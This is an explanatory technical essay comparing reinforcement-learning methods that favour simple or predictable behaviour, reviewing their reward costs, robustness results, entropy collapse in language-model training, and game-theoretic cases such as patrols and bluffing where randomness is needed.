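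In their ideal forms, the training methods would treat this task differently. RPC and SPAC would penalise the perfect robot by 3 bits per parcel, because the next label can't be predicted from what came before. LZ-SAC would also penalise it, because the sequence of bins contains no pattern to compress. Trajectory Entropy RL would apply no penalty, because its predictor can use the label. Predictability-Aware RL would apply the same penalty whatever the robot did, because the next label is random. A simplicity bias therefore harms performance on tasks that depend on detail only if it counts responding to that detail as complexity.

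### What a smaller budget or a larger weight costs

Eysenbach and colleagues limited agents to 0.3 bits per observation on Walker, a task for a simulated two-legged robot. RPC achieved a return of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for the next best method, an information bottleneck with a recurrent network as its memory, and around 530 for each of two bottlenecks without memory.

These figures compare how well the methods use a small budget of bits. They don't measure how much reward an agent loses by having a small budget, because every agent had the same one. The researchers' main stated limitation is that policies using few bits will often earn less reward on the tasks they trained on, a problem they call "likely irreconcilable".

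RPC can work with so little information partly because only the information it failed to predict counts towards its limit, and a steady gait is easy to predict. It also uses its bits selectively. On HalfCheetah, another running task, it took more bits from observations that mattered more for later reward. An agent limited to 10 bits used 10 of the 50 numbers in its internal code, and one limited to 0.3 bits used 2. Neither prediction nor selection would help much with the parcels, because every label is unpredictable and matters.

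Jarne Ornia and colleagues later trained RPC with two different budgets, which gives a rough idea of how much reward is lost under a smaller one. On Ant, a task for a four-legged robot, agents with 5 bits returned 5,640 and agents with 2 bits returned 2,084. On HalfCheetah, they returned 6,004 and 5,105. On Hopper, a task for a one-legged robot, agents with the smaller budget did slightly better, though the difference was well within the spread. RPC used the raw state in these tests instead of a learned code, which limited what information it could leave out, so the results may overstate the loss.

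Their own method gives the clearest evidence of how reward changes with the weight. They added the penalty to PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and trained ten agents at each value of k. The table shows average results over 50 episodes per agent, in which the agents always took their mean action.

| Weight k | Return on Walker | Return on Ant | Steps per Ant episode | Return on HalfCheetah |
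|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain PPO) | 3,145 | 3,014 | 808 | 5,192 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 | 3,185 | 884 | 5,116 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | 2,634 | 829 | 5,342 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | 1,612 | 965 | 5,687 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | 1,218 | 986 | 4,463 |

The standard deviations are large, mostly between 1,000 and 1,750, so the small gains at low weights may well be noise. The losses at high weights are less likely to be noise, because at k = 0.5 return on both Walker and Ant was about 60% below plain PPO's.

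These are all walking or running tasks, so a heavy penalty can lower an agent's reward even when the task is periodic. On Ant, the heavily penalised robots lasted longer before they fell, but their reward per step dropped from about 3.7 to 1.2. In the standard version of this task, a robot gets 1 point per step just for staying upright, so at the highest weight the agents earned little more than they would have by standing still. HalfCheetah has no such bonus, and a robot that stands still earns nothing, which might explain why those agents kept running.

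### Conflicting results for LZ-SAC

Saanum and colleagues tested LZ-SAC on eight simulated control tasks from the widely used DeepMind Control Suite, with five training runs per task. At worst, LZ-SAC matched SAC's learning curve, and in most tasks it learned faster and often ended with a higher return.

Two results suggest that compression was responsible for the advantage. Halving SAC's incentive to act at random did not eliminate it. The advantage did disappear when actions were rounded so coarsely that the compressor could no longer tell simple sequences from complex ones, or so finely that hardly any sequence would compress.

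SPAC reached only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return on the hopper, cheetah and walker tasks. The researchers attribute this to SPAC's sequence model, which has to learn each pattern before it can reward the agent for following it, and so restricts the policy more tightly. SPAC learned faster and earned more reward when they gave it a sequence model already trained on LZ-SAC's actions.

LZ-SAC also beat SAC on three robot-arm tasks that involve little repetition. Its solutions were often single, smooth movements, while SAC's were more convoluted and more likely to fail. A smooth reach can compress well without being periodic, so periodicity seems to be only one way a task can suit a simplicity bias. A periodic task also doesn't guarantee that LZ-SAC will do better. When agents had to learn from camera images, LZ-SAC scored higher than SAC on five of six tasks, but on Cheetah Run, which is periodic,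 it scored 307 against SAC's 396.

The results were very different in a 2025 study by You and colleagues, who ran each method 20 times on six locomotion tasks. One task, H1 Walk, uses a model of a commercial humanoid robot, and the other five come from the DeepMind Control Suite.

| Task | Forces the agent controls | SAC | LZ-SAC | RPC | Trajectory Entropy RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 4 | 683 | 593 | 568 | 920 |
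| Walker Walk | 6 | 962 | 939 | 940 | 972 |
| Cheetah Run | 6 | 811 | 787 | 772 | 842 |
| Quadruped Walk | 12 | 738 | 595 | 842 | 918 |
| H1 Walk | 19 | 85 | 5 | 26 | 137 |
| Humanoid Walk | 21 | 317 | 1 | 53 | 479 |

Here LZ-SAC scored below SAC on every task. The 90% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap on the first four tasks, so the difference is clear only for the two humanoids, which were not in the original LZ-SAC experiments. Still, Hopper Stand, Cheetah Run and Quadruped Walk appear in both papers, and LZ-SAC outperformed SAC on them only in the original paper.

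Differences in the set-up could explain much of this. Saanum and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher. They also had their agents hold each action for several steps, such as four on Cheetah Run and eight on Hopper Stand. For the hopper and walker tasks, they chose the number of steps that worked best. They tuned the trade-off weight for each agent and settled on 0.1 for most tasks and 0.02 for three others, including Quadruped Walk. The paper by You and colleagues describes a search for the weight of their own method but none for LZ-SAC, and its list of settings does not mention holding actions.

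A rough calculation suggests why this could matter so much for a humanoid. Each force in an LZ-SAC action lies between −1 and 1, and rounding leaves about 200 possible values, or 7.6 bits. An irregular action with 21 forces therefore takes at least 160 bits, or 20 bytes. The published code counts in bytes, so with a weight of 0.1, the agent would lose about 2 points for that action, before counting the log π term. Humanoid Walk gives at most 1 point per step. If the agent chose a new action at every step, it would score better by staying still than by walking with irregular movements. Holding each action for four steps would reduce the problem, because the agent would then receive one penalty for up to four steps of reward. This is only a guess at what went wrong, but a score of 1 looks more like a robot that never started walking than one that walked more slowly to move regularly.

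The RPC results also show how much a method's implementation can affect its score. You et al. ran both the original RPC code and their own version, which shares its SAC code with the other methods. On Quadruped Walk, the original scored 598 and the new version 842. This 244-point difference is larger than Trajectory Entropy RL's 180-point lead over SAC on the same task.

### Is a tiny penalty enough to explain the gains?

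Trajectory Entropy RL had the highest average reward on all six tasks. You et al. conjecture that predictable policies get more reward because they avoid unnecessary variation. If so, the preference for predictable behaviour did not lower reward on these tasks and may have raised it.

However, the trade-off weight was only 0.00001 in every task except Walker Walk. Even if the logarithm in the penalty had a magnitude of 100 at every step, the penalty would be 0.001 per step, or 1 point over an episode of 1,000 steps. By comparison, Trajectory Entropy RL beat SAC by 162 points on Humanoid Walk. The inequality at the start of this section implies that a perfect learner could lose very little reward from such a small weight, but it would also have little reason to change its behaviour.

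The penalty could still matter for an imperfect learner. Early in training, a humanoid falls over almost immediately and earns very little reward, so even a slight preference for simple behaviour might steer it towards movements that lead to a gait. SAC's wide confidence interval on this task (plus or minus 93) indicates that some runs went much better than others, so a slight preference could help.

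Another possible explanation is that Trajectory Entropy RL has an encoder between the state and the policy, and the larger or differently shaped network may help by itself. You et al. treat SAC as their method with the penalty's weight set to 0, but they report no run that keeps the encoder and removes the penalty. Better performance may also cause the regularity, since a robot that has learned to walk well will probably move more regularly than one that keeps stumbling, even without a penalty for irregular movement.

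The paper also tested larger weights on simplicity in Walker Walk, but reported only how well the trajectories compressed. At ten times the weight used for the reported score, the compressed files were only 2% smaller. The behaviour changed a lot only at a hundred times that weight, so we would need the return at that setting to judge how much reward the agent loses.

### Cars that stop overtaking

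Driving gives an agent more ways to simplify its task, because it can avoid situations that demand close attention. Eysenbach and colleagues trained RPC on two simulated roads. On the first, a car could pass others by moving into the oncoming lane, and agents with fewer bits passed fewer cars. On the second, the car had to stay in its lane. Agents used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and an agent with a budget of 0.1 bits limited its use of bits by staying more than 30 metres behind.

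Agents on the first road often crashed at the start, so the researchers added a penalty of 50 for a crash. To encourage aggressive driving on the second road, they made the reward (x/2000)¹⁰, where x is the distance travelled in metres. This rises so steeply that near the 2,000-metre mark, a car 30 metres further back earns about 14% less. The researchers describe how the cautious cars drove but give no figure for the return those cars gave up.

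Jarne Ornia and colleagues do give returns, for a highway and a roundabout. The agent earned reward for keeping to a desired speed and lost some for collisions. (The entropy rates are negative because the states are continuous.)

| Road | Agent | Return | Steps per episode | Average speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | PPO | 18.88 | 24.41 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| Highway | k = 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.56 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
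| Highway | k = 0.5 | 21.03 | 29.60 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
| Highway | k = 1 | 20.89 | 29.61 | 5.05 | −1.51 |
| Roundabout | PPO | 29.26 | 32.92 | 2.80 | −0.23 |
| Roundabout | k = 0.1 | 28.86 | 32.98 | 2.65 | −0.28 |
| Roundabout | k = 0.5 | 17.99 | 23.45 | 3.75 | −2.13 |
| Roundabout | k = 1 | 16.83 | 22.05 | 3.79 | −2.21 |

On the highway, the penalised agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. At k = 1 they earned about 9% less reward per step than PPO, because the reward favours speed, but their episodes lasted longer and their total return was 11% higher. A perfect learner could not have gained from the penalty, so PPO had presumably settled on a policy that took too many risks, and the penalty happened to discourage them.

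In the roundabout, the same penalty made agents drive faster. The researchers explain that the roundabout itself is the main source of complexity, so an agent can lower its entropy rate by getting through it quickly. At k = 1, the average speed was 35% higher than PPO's and the return was 42% lower. Episodes were also shorter, which may reflect collisions as well as quick exits, but the published figures don't separate the two.

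In the roundabout, the agents' reward dropped abruptly between k = 0.1 and k = 0.5. At k = 0.1 they drove much like PPO agents and earned almost as much reward, but at k = 0.5 they had switched to a different way of driving. A designer who tested only the lower weight would have concluded that predictability barely reduces reward.

### The agent that does nothing

As the trade-off weight grows, the agent comes closer to minimising the penalty alone. In an environment where little changes unless the agent acts, it can do that by never moving. An agent that always takes the same null action has no uncertainty in its actions, uses no information about the state, leaves a record that compresses to almost nothing, and makes its next state easy to predict. It fails at the task even though no agent could score better on these measures.

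The parcels show how sudden the change can be. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each correct parcel, pays λ points per bit of mutual information, and always sends the same label to the same bin. If it puts everything in bin 1, it is right one time in eight and pays nothing. Using a second bin correctly costs 0.54 bits, a third costs another 0.52, and the cost keeps falling until the last bin adds only 0.25. Each of these bins is worth the same eighth of a point. Because the later bins are cheaper than the earlier ones, a halfway policy is never best. The robot should read every label as long as λ is below 0.875/3 ≈ 0.29, and ignore them all once λ is higher. (A robot that could also choose at random would become gradually more erratic as λ rose.)

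Doing less can also make an agent look efficient. Saanum and colleagues divided each agent's return by the entropy of its actions, and SPAC had the best ratio in five of eight tasks, partly because it held some joints at a constant force. One of its walkers pushed itself along mostly with its left leg. These may be sensible ways to save effort, but an agent can also get a high ratio by doing too little. The robot that puts every parcel in bin 1 gets only one in eight right, but its actions have an entropy of 0, so its ratio is infinite.

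An agent can't always minimise the penalty by staying still, though. When the penalty covers the environment as well as the agent, as in Predictability-Aware RL, the agent may have to act first. For example, the robot with the moving obstacle had to go and switch the obstacle off. But once the obstacle stops, the robot has little reason to continue to its goal if the penalty's weight is large enough. Jarne Ornia and colleagues recognise a version of this risk, in which an agent achieves a low entropy rate by getting stuck around a small set of states.

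## Does reducing randomness harm learning and robustness?

A reinforcement-learning agent learns how good an action is by trying it. If its behaviour becomes regular too early, it may never discover a better way to do its task. Trying actions that don't currently look best is called *exploration*, and it is the main reason standard methods reward agents for acting randomly.

Suppose an agent can press two keys. The left key always gives 1 point. The right key gives 10 points one time in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. The agent tries each key once. Four times out of five, the right key gives nothing on that first press, leaving the agent with estimates of 1 for left and 0 for right. If it always presses the key with the higher estimate, it will press left forever and never get the evidence that would correct its estimate for right. Its behavior is then perfectly predictable,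 but it gets 1 point per press instead of the average of 2 it could get by pressing right.

Maximum entropy methods such as SAC deal with this through their bonus for policy entropy, which has a weight of β:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\, H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big].$$

For a single choice, the best policy under this objective picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the agent's estimate of the action's value and entropy is measured in natural logarithms.

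| β | Chance of pressing right while the estimates are 1 and 0 | Chance of pressing right once the estimates are correct | Average reward by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 1.88 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 45% | 55% | 1.55 |

With a small bonus, the agent retries the right key about once in 22,000 presses. A large bonus lets it soon learn which key is better, but it still sometimes presses the worse one. A designer can prevent those presses by training with a large bonus and then having the agent always take its most probable action, which earns 2 points at every β in the table.

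SAC's entropy bonus seems to help agents learn in practice. When Saanum and colleagues halved the bonus relative to the reward, SAC's returns often fell, even though they tested the agents without randomness in their actions.

### Robustness from random actions

An agent is robust if it still earns a high return when conditions differ from those in training. The papers on RPC and Trajectory Entropy RL both report that simple behaviour makes agents more robust. But Eysenbach and Levine, who helped develop RPC, had also argued that agents trained to be *more* random are robust, and proved two theorems to this effect in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021).

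The first concerns changes to the reward, and a single choice among N routes shows how it works. An adversary knows the policy but not which route the agent will pick this time. It lowers the reward of each route i by an amount d_i, which can be negative, subject to

$$\sum_i e^{d_i} \le N.$$

The adversary can lower the agent's average reward by at most log N − H(π). The worst-case reward is therefore the ordinary expected reward plus the policy's entropy, H(π), minus the constant log N. Apart from the constant, this is the maximum entropy objective with β = 1. If two routes are worth 1 point each, a robot that always goes left can lose up to 0.69 points, while one that tosses a coin loses nothing on average. This is because the adversary can lower one reward only by raising the other at least as much. Eysenbach and Levine prove a version of this result for whole episodes.

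Their second theorem covers changes in how the environment responds to actions, and it is weaker. It gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, and only if the agent trains on a modified reward,

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t) + H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where T is the number of steps and r is positive. The theorem covers changes up to a certain size, which is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a wider guarantee. The guarantee does not extend to the reward that the agent trained on.

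The last term in the modified reward is the surrogate from Predictability-Aware RL with the opposite sign. Predictability-Aware RL penalises an agent for entering a slippery patch, but this reward gives it a bonus, on the grounds that random surroundings are harder for an adversary to exploit. The two recommendations conflict unless every state is equally random, which makes the term a constant.

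In Eysenbach and Levine's simulations, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The agent given standard training always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum entropy agent had learned many routes and often got around it. In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers used a program to search for the most damaging way to move the hole. Both agents coped with small shifts. When the hole moved 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum entropy agent succeeded, and neither succeeded at larger shifts.

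When the researchers displaced the puck in the middle of an episode, only the agent with the largest bonus coped with the larger displacements. Random movement alone was not enough for robustness. In a navigation task, a standard agent with added noise could get past a new obstacle only by also straying into costly areas, while the maximum entropy agent acted almost deterministically near those areas and more randomly elsewhere.

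Their test of changed rewards is less informative. The worst-case reward was r − log π(a | s), which averages to the ordinary reward plus the policy's entropy. The maximum entropy agents had trained on this quantity, so it isn't surprising that they scored best on it.

### Are the two claims compatible?

Random actions and simple behaviour can protect an agent from different things. Suppose a robot can leave a room by two equally good doors.

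| Robot | Policy entropy | Mutual information between state and action | Gets out after someone locks the left door | Can a camera fault change its choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0 bits | 0 bits | never | no |
| Tosses a coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | half the time | no |
| Goes left on a red lamp, right on green | 0 bits | 1 bit | half the time | yes |

A camera fault affects a robot only if its actions depend on what it sees. Saanum and colleagues give this reason for expecting agents with low mutual information to tolerate noisy observations. A locked door is most harmful to a robot that knows only one way out. The robot that follows the lamp copes with a locked door as well as the one that tosses a coin, but an adversary who can also see the lamp could always lock whichever door the robot is about to choose.

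Both theories favour the robot that tosses a coin. Making actions more random within each state lowers the mutual information between states and actions, if the overall mix of actions stays the same. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that some of the known benefits of maximum entropy training may come from compression, since it is a special case of RPC.

The theories conflict over the robot that always goes left, which is as simple as a robot can be but has no randomness to help it get around a locked door. The conflict is therefore over determinism, not simplicity in general. A penalty on mutual information need not make an agent deterministic, but a penalty on the entropy of its actions may.

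LZ-SAC and Trajectory Entropy RL reward regular sequences but keep SAC's bonus for randomness. An agent can partly satisfy both aims, for instance by choosing at random between two gaits and then sticking to one. RPC also has an entropy bonus, which applies to its internal code. So when researchers compare these methods with SAC, all the agents have a bonus for randomness, and SAC's agents lack only the preference for simplicity. These comparisons can't show whether removing the bonus would make agents less robust.

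### What the robustness tests measured

There are two ways to score these tests, and they can lead to different conclusions. The absolute score is how much reward the agent earns under a disturbance. The share retained is that score divided by what the same agent earns without the disturbance. A buyer probably cares more about the absolute score, but the share retained is better for judging whether a method makes agents robust or just good at the task. A bad agent can also retain a large share. For example, the robot that puts every parcel in bin 1 retains 100% of its score when its camera fails.

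Without training the agents any further, You and colleagues disturbed their six locomotion tasks by adding random noise to the agents' actions or observations, or by changing the robot's mass. The table shows the average share of reward that agents retained under the strongest disturbances.

| Disturbance | Trajectory Entropy RL | RPC | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise (standard deviation 0.3) | 90.1% | 90.7% | 68.4% | 89.1% |
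| Observation noise (standard deviation 0.1) | 78.8% | 79.9% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Half the mass | 75.5% | 73.7% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| One and a half times the mass | 80.3% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 73.2% |

Under the strongest action noise, Trajectory Entropy RL had by far the highest average score, at 0.89, compared with 0.56 for RPC and 0.37 for LZ-SAC, on a scale where 1 is the best method's noise-free score on each task. But RPC kept a slightly larger share of its noise-free reward. It scored lower under noise because it also scored lower without noise, at about 0.62.

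The noise tests therefore give little evidence that a preference for simplicity helps. SAC, which has no such preference, came within about a point of Trajectory Entropy RL on both, and the paper gives no margins of error for these shares. The mass tests are better evidence, because SAC lost 6 to 7 points more than Trajectory Entropy RL on them. LZ-SAC did worse than SAC on every test except the one with extra mass, so compressible actions are evidently not enough to make an agent robust.

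Saanum and colleagues also tested observation noise on seven tasks. LZ-SAC earned the most reward at every noise level, and they conclude that it was the most robust of their agents. But its reward fell to 28% of what it earned without noise, and SAC's fell to 30%, while SPAC and MIRACLE lost a smaller share. Most of LZ-SAC's advantage under noise probably came from already being better at the tasks without noise.

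One comparison of RPC with other methods avoids this problem. Eysenbach and colleagues withheld a random fraction of observations from agents on the HalfCheetah and Walker tasks. RPC filled the gaps with its own predictions, while most of the other agents used separately learned models. All the agents did about equally well when they received every observation, but RPC earned more reward when many were missing, as one would expect of an agent that has learned to depend little on new observations.

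In other tests on the four-legged Ant, small adversarial pushes flipped agents that used 3 bits or more, while agents that used fewer stayed upright. Agents with fewer bits also coped better with heavier bodies and slippery ground. But the researchers had to change weight and friction much more than earlier studies did, because standard agents already coped with smaller changes.

### Entropy collapse in language models

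Some of the clearest evidence that training can remove too much randomness comes from language models. Developers often train them on problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely.

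This process is a feedback loop. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that reinforcing successful answers concentrates the policy, so the model explores less and finds fewer new successes to reinforce. The result is *entropy collapse*, in which policy entropy falls close to zero early in training. *STARE* (2026) notes that the answers within each group become alike, which limits how long training remains useful. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

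In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues measured how performance R changes as entropy H falls. Without any measures to preserve entropy, their training runs closely followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Performance can rise no higher than b − a, which it reaches when the entropy is gone. For example, a model that starts at H = 0.6 has made 87% of its possible gain by the time H reaches 0.1. According to a June 2025 summary of the paper, which covers eleven models, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, and 76% of the eventual improvement came in the same period. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 to within about 1 percentage point.

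Entropy falls when training makes already likely tokens more likely, and it rises when an unlikely token leads to a good result. The first happens far more often. Cui and colleagues therefore limited the updates for the small share of tokens that contribute most to the fall. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, they report that one such method, KL-Cov, raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, KL-Cov kept it more than ten times higher.

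These results also show the limits of the formula, since the models ended up with both more entropy and better performance. The formula describes what happens when nobody controls entropy, not an unavoidable trade-off. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus.

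More entropy is not always better, though. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training ranged from 0.63 on an instruction-following test to −0.89 on a coding test. *SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried fixed entropy bonuses on a 7-billion-parameter model. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 gave average scores of 51.71, 51.10 and 47.23, compared with 51.60 without a bonus. The paper's own method, which steers entropy towards a target, reached 54.84. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite of entropy collapse, *entropy explosion*, in which excessive randomness in the answers drowns out the learning signal.

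The kind of randomness that training removes may matter more than the amount. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, only one of which is right, and training teaches it to always give the right one. Its entropy falls by 2 bits, and it loses nothing useful. Entropy would fall by the same amount if the model had been equally likely to use any of four valid methods of solving the problem and training left it with one, but it would have lost three methods that might work on other problems.

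Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tried to separate these cases. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six algorithms and found that entropy did not predict which models would be most accurate. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. At the end of training, wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones for every model they report, so some of the randomness that training removes is probably error. But the variety of valid solution methods also shrank wherever they could measure it. They trained each combination of model and algorithm only once, so small differences between the algorithms may be chance.

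### Randomness in training and randomness in use

People who work with an agent usually meet it after training, when it may no longer need to explore, so it can act erratically in simulation and still be predictable in use. Eysenbach and colleagues propose a similar split for RPC, whose preference for predictable states could keep an agent away from the most informative ones. The agent would gather as much information as possible while exploring, but use as little as possible in its final policy.

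Removing randomness at the end of training makes an agent less robust if its robustness depends on that randomness. In Eysenbach and Levine's second theorem, the policy's entropy guarantees the size of the changes covered, and a deterministic policy has no entropy. Some of the benefit may survive in what the agent learned. An agent whose random actions often made it stumble in training has a reason to keep away from a ledge, and it will probably still do so once it stops stumbling. But an agent that has settled on one door may keep trying that door after someone locks it.

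Randomness can also be useful when an agent gets several attempts and someone can check the results. Among Yu and colleagues' larger models, the one trained with an algorithm called DAPO was the most accurate on MATH500 when each model gave only its most probable answer, with 77.2%. When the models could sample 64 answers and needed only one to be right, DAPO's model solved 92.6% of the problems, and two others did better, with 94.0% and 94.8%. (Games against opponents are a separate case, because there an agent may need randomness even on a single attempt.)

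Training and use are not separate for an agent that keeps learning on the job. A robot that is still working out the best way to hand over a tool has to try different ways, and the person reaching for the tool won't know which one it will use.

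## Which tasks require an agent to be unpredictable?

An agent needs to be unpredictable when someone else gains from its losses and can act on a forecast of what it will do. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Every move loses to another, and the winner takes a point from the loser. Because one player's gain is always the other's loss, this is a *zero-sum game*.

A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against the opponent's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always throws rock is paper, which wins every round. A player who always throws paper or always throws scissors can be beaten the same way. But a player who throws rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who knows those probabilities.

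If a player throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent gains on average r − s points per round by throwing paper, s − p by throwing rock and p − r by throwing scissors. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that throws 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. An opponent who always throws rock gains on average 0.4 points per round against it.

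Another of their programs cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order. It throws each exactly a third of the time, but an opponent who spots the cycle wins every round. So besides having the right frequencies, the next throw has to be uncertain to someone who has seen all the earlier ones. The entropy rate measures this uncertainty. The best strategy has an entropy rate of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per round, the most that three actions allow.

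The general result is the *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when the players use strategies x and y. In any zero-sum game with finitely many actions, if both players may use mixed strategies,

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v.$$

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows x. The middle is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can limit a first player who knows y. v is the *value* of the game, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. If both players had to commit to a single throw, the left side would be −1 and the middle 1, so the theorem depends on randomness in this game.

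The *exploitability* of a strategy x is the game's value minus the strategy's guaranteed payoff, v − min_y u(x, y). It is 0.4 for the program that favours scissors and 1 for the one that cycles. A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Ganzfried (2022) notes in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but that outside two-player zero-sum games, following an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a player any particular payoff.

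The theorem holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities, provided they don't know the outcome of the draw. The draw can come from a strong pseudorandom generator as long as the opponent doesn't have the seed.

### A guard with two sites

Few tasks call for maximum randomness. Suppose one guard can protect either site A, worth 1, or site B, worth 3. An intruder knows the guard's strategy, but not where the guard is on a given night, and robs one site. The guard loses that site's value if it is unprotected and nothing otherwise.

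If the guard protects B with probability p, the guard loses p on average when the intruder robs A and 3(1 − p) when the intruder robs B. The intruder picks whichever loss is larger. A guard who always protects B loses 1, because the intruder goes to A, and one who splits the nights evenly loses 1.5 on average, because the intruder goes to B. The guard's average loss is smallest when these two losses are equal, p = 3(1 − p), so the guard should protect B three-quarters of the time, for an average loss of 0.75.

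The intruder's side of the game gives the same number, as the theorem requires. If the intruder robs A three-quarters of the time, the guard loses 0.75 on average at either post. (It may seem odd that the intruder mostly goes for the cheaper site, but that is the one the guard usually leaves open.)

The best strategy has an entropy of 0.81 bits. An even split has 1 bit, the maximum, and is worse than no randomness at all. The right amount depends on the payoffs:

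| Value of B (A is worth 1) | Best share of nights at B | Entropy of that strategy | Loss with that strategy | Loss if always at B | Loss with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.81 bits | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.99 | 1 | 49.5 |

Mixing halves the guard's loss when the sites are equally valuable, but reduces it by only 1% when one site is worth 99 times as much as the other. In the second case, a designer might reasonably prefer a guard who always stays at the more valuable site.

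The example also shows roughly what an entropy penalty would do. Suppose the guard of the sites worth 1 and 3 trains against an intruder who always finds the best response, and loses λ points per bit of entropy. The guard's total loss is 1 if it always protects B, and 0.75 + 0.81λ if it uses the best mixture. As long as λ is below about 0.31, the penalty changes nothing. Above that, the guard switches abruptly to always protecting B, and the loss from robberies rises by a third. A bonus for entropy doesn't change the best mixture until it reaches about 1.9 points per bit, after which it moves the guard towards an even split. A modest penalty or bonus is therefore harmless here, unlike the heavy penalty on the walking robots.

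*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) mentions two cases outside security where the same logic applies. Shops hold sales at random times so that rivals and shoppers can't anticipate their prices, and tax authorities randomly choose whom to audit to deter evasion.

### Patrols

An intruder who can watch the guard for several weeks may learn the order of the guard's posts as well as their frequencies. Suppose the guard repeatedly spends three nights at B and then one at A. The frequencies are right, but the entropy rate is 0 because the schedule is fixed. An intruder who knows the schedule and robs the open site every night takes 1 on three nights and 3 on the fourth, an average of 1.5. An intruder who robs only once can wait until the guard is at A and take 3. If the guard instead picks the post at random each night, independently and with the same frequencies, the intruder can't average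 more than 0.75 per robbery.

Several groups have therefore designed agents that maximise the entropy rate of their paths. Jarne Ornia and colleagues, whose method minimises the entropy rate, say these groups aim for unpredictable behaviour. They point out that the groups' methods require full knowledge of how the environment responds and involve solving a non-linear optimisation problem.

Maximising the entropy rate gives the right schedule for the guard if the designer first fixes the share of nights at each site. Among all schedules that spend three-quarters of the nights at B, choosing the site independently each night has the highest entropy rate, at 0.81 bits per night. Without that constraint, maximising the entropy rate would give an even split.

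The layout of a building can make this worse. Suppose a guard patrols three rooms in a row and can stay put or step into an adjoining room. The patrol with the highest entropy rate, 1.27 bits per step, spends half its time in the middle room, because that room offers the most choices, and a quarter in each end room. If everything valuable is in one end room, this guard is away from it three-quarters of the time, while a guard who stayed in that room would lose nothing.

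Even with the right frequencies, a random patrol isn't always best. It helps against an intruder who is quick enough to break in between scheduled visits. But if breaking into A takes five nights of tunnelling, and a single visit by the guard stops it, the fixed schedule always catches the intruder, because the guard is at A every fourth night. With independent draws, the guard stays away from A for five nights in a row with probability 0.75⁵, or 24%.

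### Bluffing

You et al. did not test their claim that a simplicity bias can harm poker players, but a small version of the game shows why the claim is plausible.

Ganzfried analyses a game in which two players each put $0.50 into the pot. The first player is dealt a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, and only the first player sees which it is. The first player can then *check* (bet nothing), in which case the better hand wins the pot, or bet. If the first player bets, the second can *fold* and give up the pot, or *call* by matching the bet, in which case the better hand wins everything.

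Suppose the pot and the bet are both $1. The first player should always bet with a winning hand, but has to decide how often to *bluff*, or bet with a losing hand.

If the second player calls, they win $2 if the bet was a bluff and lose $1 if it wasn't. If a fraction f of all bets are bluffs, calling earns 2f − (1 − f) dollars on average, and folding earns 0. The two are equal when f is one third. Winning hands make up half of all deals, and the first player bets all of them, so bluffs should make up a quarter of deals, or half of all losing hands.

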